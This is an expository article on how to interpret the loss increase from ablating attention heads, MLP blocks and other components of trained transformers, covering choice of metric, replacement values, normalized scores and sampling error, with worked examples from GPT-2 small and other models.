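# What the loss increase from an ablation says about a model's reliance on a component

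## What is an ablation, and what is it meant to show?

In neural network research, an ablation is an experiment on a trained model. A researcher replaces the output of one part while the model runs, without changing any weights, and measures how much worse the predictions become. The part can be as small as a single neuron or as large as a whole layer. If the predictions get much worse, researchers usually conclude that the model relies on that part. This inference is common in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network carries out, and in pruning, the practice of removing parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. Most of the evidence on whether the inference is correct comes from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

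### What a transformer computes

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss on one prediction, measured in nats, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. The average loss over a body of text is called the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces.

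Inside the model, each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularized the view of the transformer that goes with this name: every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Each layer contributes twice,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

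The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which run in parallel. A head moves information between positions. It computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, transforms it linearly and adds the result at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons.

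A normalization step follows the last layer. It typically subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned rescaling. A final matrix, the unembedding, then turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities, so the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole readout as $p = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{LN}(h_L))$.

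Removing a component from a transformer changes more than that component's own contribution to the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits as a sum with one term for each head and each MLP block, plus one for the original token. Their formula leaves out the final normalization, which divides by the spread of the whole vector, so deleting a large term changes the scale of every remaining term. Later components also take the altered stream as their input, so their own terms change too.

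### The ablation effect

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the quantity that most of these experiments report in some version:

$$\Delta = P(\text{ablated model}) - P(\text{intact model}).$$

Here $P$ is a measure of performance, usually a loss, and the two models differ only in the value of the ablated component. Later components still run normally on the inputs they receive.

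The choice of $P$ matters more than it may seem. Many researchers score both models against the token that really came next. Li and Janson prefer to score the ablated model against the intact model's own predictions. On their measure the intact model is perfect by construction, so an ablation can register only as damage or as no change. Scored against real text, $\Delta$ can be negative, and sometimes is. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) is devoted to finding sets of about three attention heads whose removal makes a model better at a task. (For measures where higher is better, such as accuracy, the signs flip.)

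In practice an ablation is a few lines of code. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a switch $\xi_h$ that was normally 1 and set it to 0 for the head under study. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same switches to heads and MLP blocks in current models. Instead of zero, the replacement can be the component's average output or its output on a different input, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Replacement with values from another input is also called activation patching, which *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats as one kind of ablation.

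An ablation's effect can be averaged over many documents or measured on a single prediction. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) subtracts the unablated model's loss from the ablated model's loss at each position in the text and averages the difference over 10,000 web documents. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives an example with a single prediction. Ablating selected pieces of one attention layer's output at one position lowered the probability of a closing angle bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, a loss increase of about 3.6 nats on that token.

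"Ablation" has a second meaning in machine learning. Papers that introduce a new architecture usually contain an "ablation study", in which researchers leave out part of the design, train the system again and compare the scores. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from ablating a trained network and shows how much the results can differ. The paper studies DETR, a transformer that locates objects in images. When DETR's designers removed all the encoder blocks before training, average precision fell by only 3.9 percentage points, while a change to the decoder lowered it by 8.2. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected the trained model to be most sensitive in the decoder's attention. They tested this by setting random parts of the attention weights to zero, which is slightly different from replacing an output, and found that the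 encoder was the most sensitive part. Zeroing half of its self-attention weights lowered the localization score by 39 points.

The two sets of scores use different metrics, so their sizes are not comparable, but the reversal makes sense. A network trained without a part can learn to work without it, while a network that loses the part after training gets no further training in which to adjust. Retraining therefore tests whether the design needs the part, whereas ablation, as the term is used from here on, tests what happens to one trained model when the part is removed.

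### The usual inference

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) summarizes ablation as removing a head, measuring the change in performance, and inferring how necessary the head is. The full argument has more steps, and each one needs an assumption.

If the loss rises when a component's output is replaced, the replacement caused the rise, apart from sampling error, because the runs with and without it use the same weights and inputs. Researchers then conclude that the component had been contributing to the predictions. That conclusion follows only if the loss rose because the model lost what the component computed. The replacement value can also raise the loss itself, for instance by giving later layers a vector unlike anything that occurred in training.

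People also conclude from an unchanged loss that the component does little, which assumes that the rest of the model behaves as it did before the ablation. If another component compensates for the missing one, the loss can stay flat even though the missing component helped lower the loss in the intact model.

If ablating one head raises the loss by 0.3 nats and ablating another raises it by 0.1, the usual conclusion is that the model relies more on the first head. This assumes that the replacement was about equally harsh for both heads and that a head's effect does not depend on which other heads are present. Kadem and Zheng find this second assumption in an influential 2020 formal treatment of explanations by Jacovi and Goldberg, and they add that it frequently fails in neural networks, where heads interact through the residual stream.

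Many papers also infer a particular kind of reliance from a large loss increase. Some take it as a sign of specialization, meaning that the component serves some inputs or tasks much more than others. Others take it as a sign of fragility, meaning that the model loses much of its performance when a small part is removed. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) is a typical example of the first interpretation. It studies a tiny model with four layers of four heads, zeroing each head in turn before, during and after a transition in training. Before the transition, zeroing any one head raises the loss by at most 0.02 nats. During the transition, on one version of the task, zeroing one head in the first layer raises the loss by 1.41 nats, and the paper treats this as consistent with that head being the first to specialize.

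The head may have been specialized. But ablating each of the other three heads in the same layer at that point raised the loss by between 1.0 and 1.3 nats, so the difference is weak evidence for a division of labour. After the transition, ablating any one of the four raised the loss by between 3.1 and 3.7 nats. An average loss also doesn't show which inputs a head helps with, and specialization is about those inputs. The paper includes the caveat that zeroing a head gives later layers inputs from outside their normal range.

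### From brain lesions to attention heads

In the early nineteenth century, the French anatomist Pierre Flourens applied the same reasoning to animals' brains, removing parts and observing what the animals could no longer do. According to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, they lost coordination and balance without the cerebellum, and movement and judgment without the cerebrum. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* records two objections from his contemporary Gall: that the operation's effects might extend beyond the removed area, and that the loss of a function did not prove that the missing part had been solely responsible for it.

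Lesions nevertheless became a main source of knowledge about the brain. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) traces the method from Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke, who tied specific impairments to local brain damage, to the twentieth-century patient H.M. After surgeons removed much of his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus, he could no longer form new memories. Brenda Milner and her colleagues inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring them. Genon and colleagues consider the causal link between damage and deficit the method's great strength. Its weaknesses are that lesions aren't assigned at random, so a patient may have had other problems beforehand, and that brains adapt after an injury. Prior problems aren't a concern with an artificial network, because the ablated model can be compared with the intact one. The network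 also doesn't relearn during the experiment, although its later layers do respond to the change.

Allen Newell brought the word "ablation" into computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. He was thinking of engineered systems whose builders could not tell how much each part contributed. Deep learning researchers later revived the explicit analogy with neuroscience. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) fixed the activity of a growing number of units in image classifiers at a constant value and plotted accuracy against the number ablated. They called a network more "reliant" the faster its accuracy fell, so reliance here was a property of the whole network. They also checked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter most. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues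 (2019) argued for ablation as a general tool and found that redundant representations gave their networks some robustness to damage.

The founding study for transformers is by Michel and colleagues. They stated the usual inference explicitly, that a head is "obviously important" if performance is significantly worse without it, and "redundant given the rest of the model" if performance is comparable. Then they removed heads one at a time from a large English-to-French translation model. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder made a statistically significant difference to BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, and for 4 of those 8 the score went up. The largest drop was about half a point, from a baseline of 36.05.

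They also reduced whole layers to their single best head. This did little harm in most layers, but in the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder it lowered the score by at least 13.5 points. Heads that mattered on one test set tended to matter on a second one from a different domain, with a correlation above 0.5, which suggests that the effects were more than noise. When they pruned heads cumulatively across the entire model, they could remove about 20 percent from the translation model and 40 percent from the language model BERT before performance visibly suffered. Beyond that, it dropped sharply. To choose which heads to prune, an estimate based on gradients, the sensitivity of the loss to a small change in each switch, worked better than the single-head ablation scores. In the first epochs of training a smaller translation model, performance fell in proportion to the share of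 heads removed, as though all heads mattered about equally. Only later in training could some heads be removed with little effect.

Pruning remains one of the main uses of ablation. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) applies the method to two small models that combine ordinary attention with a second mechanism, to judge which of the two mechanisms a compressed model could do without. The second mechanism in Qwen3.5-0.8B is linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. In Falcon-H1-0.5B it is a state-space module, which carries information along the text in a running state. Removing all the layers of either kind from Qwen3.5-0.8B lowered its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 49 percent to around the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that a compressed version could not drop either mechanism entirely.

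The other main use of ablation is circuit discovery. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a circuit as a minimal part of the network's computational graph responsible for a given task. Ablation tests whether a proposed circuit is correct. If it is, the model should still perform the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and perform it worse when the circuit itself is ablated. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks in this way, and finds three attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belong to all six circuits.

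### Indirect object identification

One of those six tasks, indirect object identification (IOI), has become a standard test case for new methods. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it and studied it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A typical sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong answer is "John", the subject.

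Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences this margin averaged 3.56, which corresponds to a right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of the sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 percent for the same model, probably because there the right name has to beat every other word as well. The margin does not include other words, so an ablation that lowers the logits of both names equally raises the loss without changing the margin.

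Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, and others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name. The name-mover heads at the end of the chain, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero), attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

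To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with their averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserved the grammar but removed the clue to the answer. Knocking out all three name movers at once reduced the margin by only 5 percent, far less than one would usually infer from their direct effects on it, which were the largest positive effects of any heads in the model. The margin fell so little because other heads, which had contributed little until then, took over the copying.

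## How large is a loss increase of a given number of nats?

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss in nats. A model with a perplexity of 20 has the same average loss as one that guesses uniformly among 20 tokens. If an ablation raises the average loss by $\Delta$ nats, it multiplies perplexity by $e^{\Delta}$ and the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities by $e^{-\Delta}$. A rise of 0.05 nats (0.072 bits) therefore multiplies perplexity by about 1.051 and the geometric mean probability by about 0.951. For small rises, each hundredth of a nat adds about one percent to perplexity. For larger rises, the increase is more than proportional. A rise of 0.3 nats adds 35 percent to perplexity, 1 nat adds 172 percent, and 3 nats makes it about 20 times as large.

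Published effects cover much of that range, even within one model. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) ablates single attention heads in five layers of GPT-2 small and measures how far the predictions move from the intact model's. The largest shift is 0.005, about 1/24 of the shift from ablating the MLP block in the same layer. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed each head of the same model on a copying task. Each prompt gives four words and then repeats the first three, and the model should produce the fourth. Ablating one of the five most important heads raised the loss by 0.41 nats on average, enough to lower the probability of the right word from about 0.44 to about 0.29. The two experiments use different metrics, but much of the gap probably comes from the text, because all of Huang's test predictions require copying and few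 predictions in ordinary text do.

### What an average hides

Suppose that ablating one head raises the loss by 0.04 nats on every token, so that each correct token loses 4 percent of its probability. Ablating another head raises the loss by 2 nats on 2 percent of tokens, reducing the correct token's probability to 14 percent of its former value, and doesn't change the loss on the other tokens. Both ablations raise the average loss by 0.04 nats.

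Real heads can be closer to the second case. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the right name's logit in indirect object identification. On ordinary web text, the head reduces loss by lowering the logits of words that the model would otherwise repeat wrongly. Half of this reduction came from the 5 percent of predictions where the head helped most, so the average prediction in that group benefited roughly 19 times as much as the average prediction outside it.

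Average loss can also rise when most predictions improve. Loss has no upper limit but can't fall below zero, so a few large increases can outweigh many small decreases. If an ablation cuts the correct token's probability from 0.5 to 0.0005 on one token in a hundred, that adds 0.069 nats to the average. The average would still rise if the loss on every other token fell by 0.05 nats.

Breaking the average down requires no further experiments, since the ablation already produces a loss for every token. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, for instance, reports losses by position, which can reveal heads that matter only after a long context. Sorting tokens by the size of the effect, as McDougall and colleagues did, is better when nobody knows in advance which tokens a component helps predict.

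### Equal changes in logits have unequal costs

Even on a single token, the loss increase depends on how confident the model was beforehand. Take a case with only two candidate tokens, and let $m$ be the correct token's logit minus the other's. The softmax gives the correct token a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so the loss is

$$L(m) = \ln(1 + e^{-m}).$$

The table applies the same damage, a loss of two logits, at four starting points.

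| Margin before and after | Probability of the correct token | Fall in probability | Loss increase (nats) | Does the top guess change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 4 | 0.998 → 0.982 | 0.016 | 0.016 | No |
| 3 → 1 | 0.953 → 0.731 | 0.222 | 0.265 | No |
| 1 → −1 | 0.731 → 0.269 | 0.462 | 1.000 | Yes |
| −4 → −6 | 0.018 → 0.002 | 0.016 | 1.984 | No |

The fall from 1 to −1 raises the loss over 60 times as much as the fall from 6 to 4, because the curve is steeper there. With the other logits fixed, lowering the correct token's logit by a small amount $\delta$ raises the loss by about $(1-p)\,\delta$, where $p$ is the correct token's probability. At $p = 0.99$, the loss rises by only about a hundredth of the drop in the logit.

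An ablation can therefore look harmless just because the model was confident. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 small favors the correct name over the other name by an average of 3.56 logits. An ablation that cut this margin by two logits would remove more than half of it, but the loss computed over only the two names would rise by only 0.16 nats.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider logits the more natural unit for a component's contribution because, apart from the final normalization, each component adds a certain amount to the margin, whatever the others have added. The effect on probability depends on the starting point. In their example, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. This is a good argument for using logits to find out what a component computes. For deciding whether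 a compressed model can do without the component, however, the small loss increase is the right measure, because the model's margin was large enough that removing the component's contribution had little effect on the prediction.

### Which metric answers which question

| Metric | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the true tokens | Does the model predict real text worse? | Lost margin where the model is confident |
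| Divergence from the intact model | How far do the predictions move? | Whether they move towards the truth or away from it |
| Logit difference | How does the balance between two chosen answers shift? | Changes that affect both answers equally, or only other tokens |
| Accuracy | How often is the top guess right? | Any change that leaves the top guess in place |
| Rank of the correct token | How many tokens score higher than the correct one? | Changes in confidence that leave the order intact |

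The divergence in the second row is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the intact model assigns probabilities $p(y)$ and the ablated model $q(y)$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions is the loss increase expected if the next token were drawn from the intact model's predictions. When those predictions match the real frequencies of tokens, the divergence equals the loss increase on real text, on average. Otherwise, the loss can fall even though the divergence is positive. Suppose the intact model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8, and the ablation changes both to 0.5. The loss on the correct token falls by 0.92 nats, while the divergence is 0.19 nats. McDougall and colleagues found that the two measures were correlated for head 10.7. They chose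 the divergence for their main analysis partly because a value of zero means that the ablation did not change the predictions.

When an ablation lowers the loss on true tokens, the reason isn't always clear. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) zeroed five random groups of ten heads in OLMo 1B, a small open model, and each ablation lowered the loss on natural text, by between 0.07 and 0.18 nats. In a related model, OLMoE-1B-7B, zeroing a selected group of 22 heads lowered the loss by 0.65 nats on one part of the text and 1.25 on the rest. Xu concludes that the selected heads contribute mostly noise. But the larger improvement came on predictions where the intact model's average loss was very high, at 7.65 nats, and overconfidence could instead explain it. If the model was often confidently wrong there, almost any damage that flattened its predictions would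 have lowered the loss. The divergence from the intact model would show how much the predictions moved, but not which explanation is right.

Logit difference has a related weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it can improve either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell. If the prompt was altered to make the model favour the wrong answer, any intervention that damages the model indiscriminately will lower that answer's logit and so appear to be an improvement. They recommend checking the two answers separately.

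### Tests of metric choice

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of metrics. Zhang and Nanda ran a model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then on a matched prompt about the Colosseum. They then reran the second prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the first run. They judged how much a component mattered by how far this brought back the answer to the first prompt. This is the reverse of an ablation, but the same metrics apply.

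In GPT-2 XL, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time and compared the effects at different tokens of the subject's name. When they corrupted the prompt by substituting a different landmark, the effect at the last token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle tokens, measured by the probability of the right answer, but 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the two metrics gave opposite rankings of the positions.

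They also tested whether each metric could detect the known heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, counting a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Probability missed head 11.10, a harmful head that makes the right name less likely. The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the altered prompts, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Detection required a fall of about 0.027, but restoring head 11.10 lowered the probability by only 0.022. Logit difference and KL divergence both detected the head. With a harsher alteration, which left the right name a probability of 0.0005, probability detected neither of the two harmful heads, while logit difference still detected both.

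Zhang and Nanda recommended logit difference over probability, partly because logit difference ignores heads that merely favour names in general. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still describes a spread in logit difference as the canonical statistic for this kind of circuit analysis. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments in language models, uses logit difference because in 59 percent of its examples "acceptable" has a probability below 0.1, where changes in probability are negligible.

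In Huang's 2026 experiments, GPT-2 small got none of 200 addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it got 99.5 percent right, and an ablation could make it much less confident without changing any of its top guesses. The log-probability of the right answer, which is the loss with its sign reversed, averaged −7.44 on addition and −0.83 on copying. This measure could change on both tasks, and Huang used it to select and test heads.

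Xu, by contrast, recommends target logit and accuracy as more reliable measures than loss. In his experiment, zeroing nine heads of Pythia 1B raised the loss on natural text by only 0.05 nats, but accuracy fell from 27.9 to 21.1 percent and the correct token's logit fell from 12.19 to 9.19. Xu takes the drop in the logit as a sign that the heads matter, and the small loss increase as a sign that later layers made up for most of the damage.

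The logit evidence is weaker than it looks. The loss on a token equals $\ln \sum_y e^{z_y}$ minus the correct token's logit, where the sum runs over the logits $z_y$ of the whole vocabulary. If the correct logit fell by 3.00 on average and the loss rose by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95 on average, offsetting nearly all of the drop in the correct logit. Subtracting 2.95 from every logit would lower the first term by the same amount without changing any prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against using raw logits because their baseline is arbitrary. The lower accuracy is better evidence because it shows that the ablation changed the model's top guesses, but it doesn't show that later layers repaired anything.

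The choice of metric sometimes hardly matters. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tests a fast gradient-based estimate of patching effects on 128 neurons of Pythia-410M. The estimate had an average error of 40.9 percent with either probability or log-probability as the metric, and 38.9 percent with logit difference. Patching a single neuron changes the output only slightly, and over a small enough change each metric is nearly linear, so changes in the metrics are almost proportional to one another on any one prediction. This proportionality fails when the change is large, or when a researcher compares predictions that started at different levels of confidence.

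Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run. They trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree. That advice suits tasks with a clear right and wrong answer. Ordinary text rarely has one obvious alternative to the correct token, so loss and KL divergence are the practical choices there.

### Giving the number a scale

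One way to interpret a loss increase is to divide it by a larger one. This is common in research on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, from a large dictionary. To test an autoencoder, researchers insert its reconstruction into the model in place of the original activations and measure the loss. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports the result as

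$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after zeroing the activations altogether. A perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent and an autoencoder that outputs only zeros scores 0. *SAEBench* (2025) and *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) use the same score.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object to using the loss increase from zero ablation as the denominator. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference. Suppose the intact loss is 3 nats and the zero-ablated loss is 11. A score of 98.2 percent then means that the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.144 nats, which is a 15 percent increase in perplexity. If a less damaging replacement value had raised the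 loss by only 1 nat, the same reconstruction would have scored 86 percent.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that its largest autoencoder, which has 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4, recovers 98.2 percent of the loss. The paper's preferred measure is the training compute a model needs to reach the same loss. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A loss increase that leaves 98.2 percent of the loss recovered can therefore be equivalent to a 90 percent cut in pretraining compute.

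The conversion relies on a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates loss to training compute across models of one family. Returns to compute diminish, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. For example, if loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a model with a loss of 2 nats would have a loss of about 2.24 if trained with a tenth of the compute. A rise of 0.05 nats from 2 would be equivalent to losing 39 percent of the compute. The same method works for the ablation of a head or a layer, and it gives the loss increase a practical meaning that a percentage of a zero-ablation loss lacks. But a model with less training is usually somewhat worse at many things, whereas an ablated model with the same loss may have lost one ability completely. The conversion also depends on which family of models was used to fit the curve.

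Scores that aren't based on loss can also look good because of their denominators. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 percent of the variance in its activations. About 99.9 percent of that variance lay along a single direction, which is easy to reconstruct. The autoencoders left 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

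A normalized score can also exceed 100 percent. Researchers often report a circuit's logit difference as a share of the intact model's, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the circuit's can be larger. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this happens when a circuit includes the helpful components and leaves out the harmful ones. A circuit could then score exactly 100 percent by omitting some helpful components along with the harmful ones. KL divergence would reveal this, because a deviation in either direction increases it.

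Xu instead compares the loss increase with those from ablating five random groups of heads, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the five. In OLMo 1B, zeroing ten selected heads raised the loss on natural text by 1.44 nats, 36 standard deviations above the random groups. On synthetic sequences, zeroing five heads raised the loss by 1.85 nats, only 1.8 standard deviations above the random groups. The second effect is larger in nats, but the random groups' standard deviation was 16 times as large on the synthetic sequences (0.69 nats against 0.043). Xu warns that the figure of 36 is due as much to the similarity of the random groups as to the size of the effect.

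### Sampling error

A measured loss increase is an average over a finite sample, so it varies from sample to sample. The comparison should at least be paired, with the intact and ablated models run on the same tokens. If the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the difference in average loss between two separate samples of 1,000 tokens has a standard error of 0.13 nats even without any ablation. That is about three times the size of a 0.04-nat effect. In a paired comparison, the standard error comes only from variation in the per-token differences between the two models' losses.

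Effects concentrated on a few tokens are still hard to measure. For the head whose ablation raises the loss by 2 nats on 2 percent of tokens, the per-token loss differences have a standard deviation of 0.28 nats. With 1,000 independent tokens, the 95 percent interval around the average increase of 0.04 nats is about ±0.017. With 100 tokens, there is a 13 percent chance that the sample contains none of the affected tokens, in which case ablating the head would appear to have no effect. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is usually larger than it would be for the same number of independent tokens.

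Huang selected the top five heads on one half of the copying examples and measured them on the other half, so that heads ranked highly partly by luck would not inflate the result. The average was 0.41 nats, with a 95 percent interval from 0.35 to 0.47. He estimated this interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples of the same size from the data with replacement and recomputing the average. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

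Circuits can be much less stable than that. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of patching each connection between components in GPT-2 small on each input. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, so averaging over 100 independent inputs would still give a standard error of about 5 percent of the mean. But circuit discovery normally uses faster gradient-based estimates, whose standard deviation often exceeded the mean. It then applies a cutoff, so a small change in a score can add or remove a connection. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the data and repeated the procedure, two circuits shared on average only 56 percent of their combined connections. They recommend reporting this overlap and tentatively suggest 80 percent as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

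A narrow interval does not show that the ablation measured the right thing. Huang found that an "ablation" in existing code zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads together, so it did not remove any single head. Across the 144 heads, its scores had a correlation of 0.057 with those from the correct procedure, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

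## How does the replacement value change the result?

The loss increase from an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. For the median component of GPT-2 small, replacing the output with zeros increases the loss on indirect object identification nine times as much as using the fixed value that increases it least.

Let $A(x)$ be the component's output on input $x$, and let $M(x;a)$ be the model's prediction on $x$ when $a$ takes the place of that output. These are the common replacements:

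| Ablation | Replacement $a$ | What it removes | What it may insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The whole output, including any part that is the same on every input | A value that the component never produces |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | Variation around the average | An average that no single input produces |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | Everything specific to $x$ | Information about a different input |
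| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$ | Whatever differs between $x$ and a matched input $\pi(x)$ | Details of the matched input |
| Optimal | $a^*=\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(M(X;a),M(X))]$ | Everything specific to $x$ | The fixed value that best suits the test inputs |

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the same set of inputs. $L$ is the loss against the intact model's predictions, so the ablation effect is $\mathbb{E}[L(M(X;a),M(X))]$. For indirect object identification, $\pi(x)$ is the same sentence with random new names. Some researchers replace the component's output with its average over such matched prompts, called the counterfactual mean. Others add random noise to the output, which leaves part of the original information in place.

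Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write a head's output as $A(x)=\mu+\delta(x)$, an average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both terms, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every input can therefore have a large effect under zero ablation and almost none under mean ablation.

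The choice of replacement value matters for pruning. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) explain in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the component, and mean ablation is equivalent to deleting it and adding a fixed vector to the residual stream in its place. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation therefore replaces the roughly 197,000 weights of an attention head with 768 numbers. Anyone compressing a model can keep those 768 numbers, so the zero-ablation effect may overstate how much removing the head would increase the loss.

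### A worked example

Suppose that the model's output is the component's output plus some terms from elsewhere, and that the loss is the squared difference from the intact model's output. Replacing $A(x)$ with a constant $a$ then costs, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[(A(X)-a)^2]=\sigma^2+(\mu-a)^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the component's output. Let the mean be 3 and the standard deviation 1. Zero ablation has an effect of $1+9=10$. Mean ablation has an effect of 1, and so does optimal ablation, because the formula is smallest at $a=\mu$. Resample ablation has an effect of 2, since the difference between two independent outputs has twice the variance of a single output.

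The counterfactual effect depends on how similar the matched input $\pi(x)$ is to $x$. If the component's outputs on the two inputs have the same mean and standard deviation and a correlation of $\rho$, the effect is $2(1-\rho)$. This equals the resample effect when $\rho = 0$. When $\rho = 0.9$, the effect is only 0.2, well below the optimal effect, because the replacement output keeps most of the component's information about $x$.

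So the effect of a single component can be 10, 2, 1 or 0.2 depending on the replacement value, and all four are correct. Nine tenths of the zero-ablation effect comes from removing the constant 3. Half of the resample-ablation effect comes from variation in the substitute rather than from the loss of the original.

The mean is the best constant here only because the rest of the model is linear in the component's output and the loss is squared error. Li and Janson point out that in a nonlinear model the mean can be an arbitrarily poor substitute. Take a component that outputs only +1 or −1, equally often. Its mean is 0, a value the next layer has never received, so training did not constrain how that layer responds to it. Suppose the next layer squares its input. In the intact model the result is always 1, so the component's sign has no effect. Mean ablation changes the result to 0, for an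 effect of 1. Resample ablation leaves it at 1, for an effect of 0, and optimal ablation does the same by choosing either +1 or −1. A researcher relying on mean ablation would wrongly conclude that the model uses the component's signal.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the input that the model would have used. *Spoofing* is the harm caused by wrong information in the replacement value. The replacement can make the model treat the input as if it were a different input, or it can conflict with the outputs of the remaining components, which may produce activations that later layers never received in training.

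A variant of one of their examples shows how much spoofing can add to the measured loss. A classifier has two equally common inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart, giving the right label a probability of 0.99. If the component's information disappeared, the best prediction would give each label 0.5, and the KL divergence from the intact prediction would be 0.64 nats. Resample ablation instead inserts the other input's value half of the time, and the model then gives the right label a probability of only 0.01, which raises the average divergence to 2.25 nats. Both procedures remove all of the component's information about the input, but resampling also makes the model confidently predict the wrong label half of the time.

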